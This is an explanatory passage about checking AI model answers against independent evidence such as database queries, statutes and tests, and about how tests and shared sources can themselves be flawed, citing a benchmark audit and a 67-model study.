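Many decisions allow a similar check. Before shutting down the database, an operator can query it for active connections. The researchers He and Yu suggest combining network traffic, the database's transaction log and signals from the services that use it. For a legal question, someone can look up the statute. This would catch a common error, since only about half of the laws that models cited in answering Manrique and colleagues' open-ended questions were correct. Gradient Institute likewise recommends adding human review and rule-based checks to panels of models.

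Such evidence is harder to get than another model's opinion, and some questions have no test or measurement that would settle them. It can also be less independent than it looks. If the model that wrote a program also writes the test, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, and the program will pass. If every model looks up the law in the same outdated database, they share another source of error.

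Tests that people wrote or selected can be faulty as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes an audit for flaws in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that grades programs by running tests on them. A test that accepts only one output will reject a correct program that produces a different valid one. The 67-model study had this problem with its programming questions. The number that every model failed fell from five to zero once the grading accepted every valid output.
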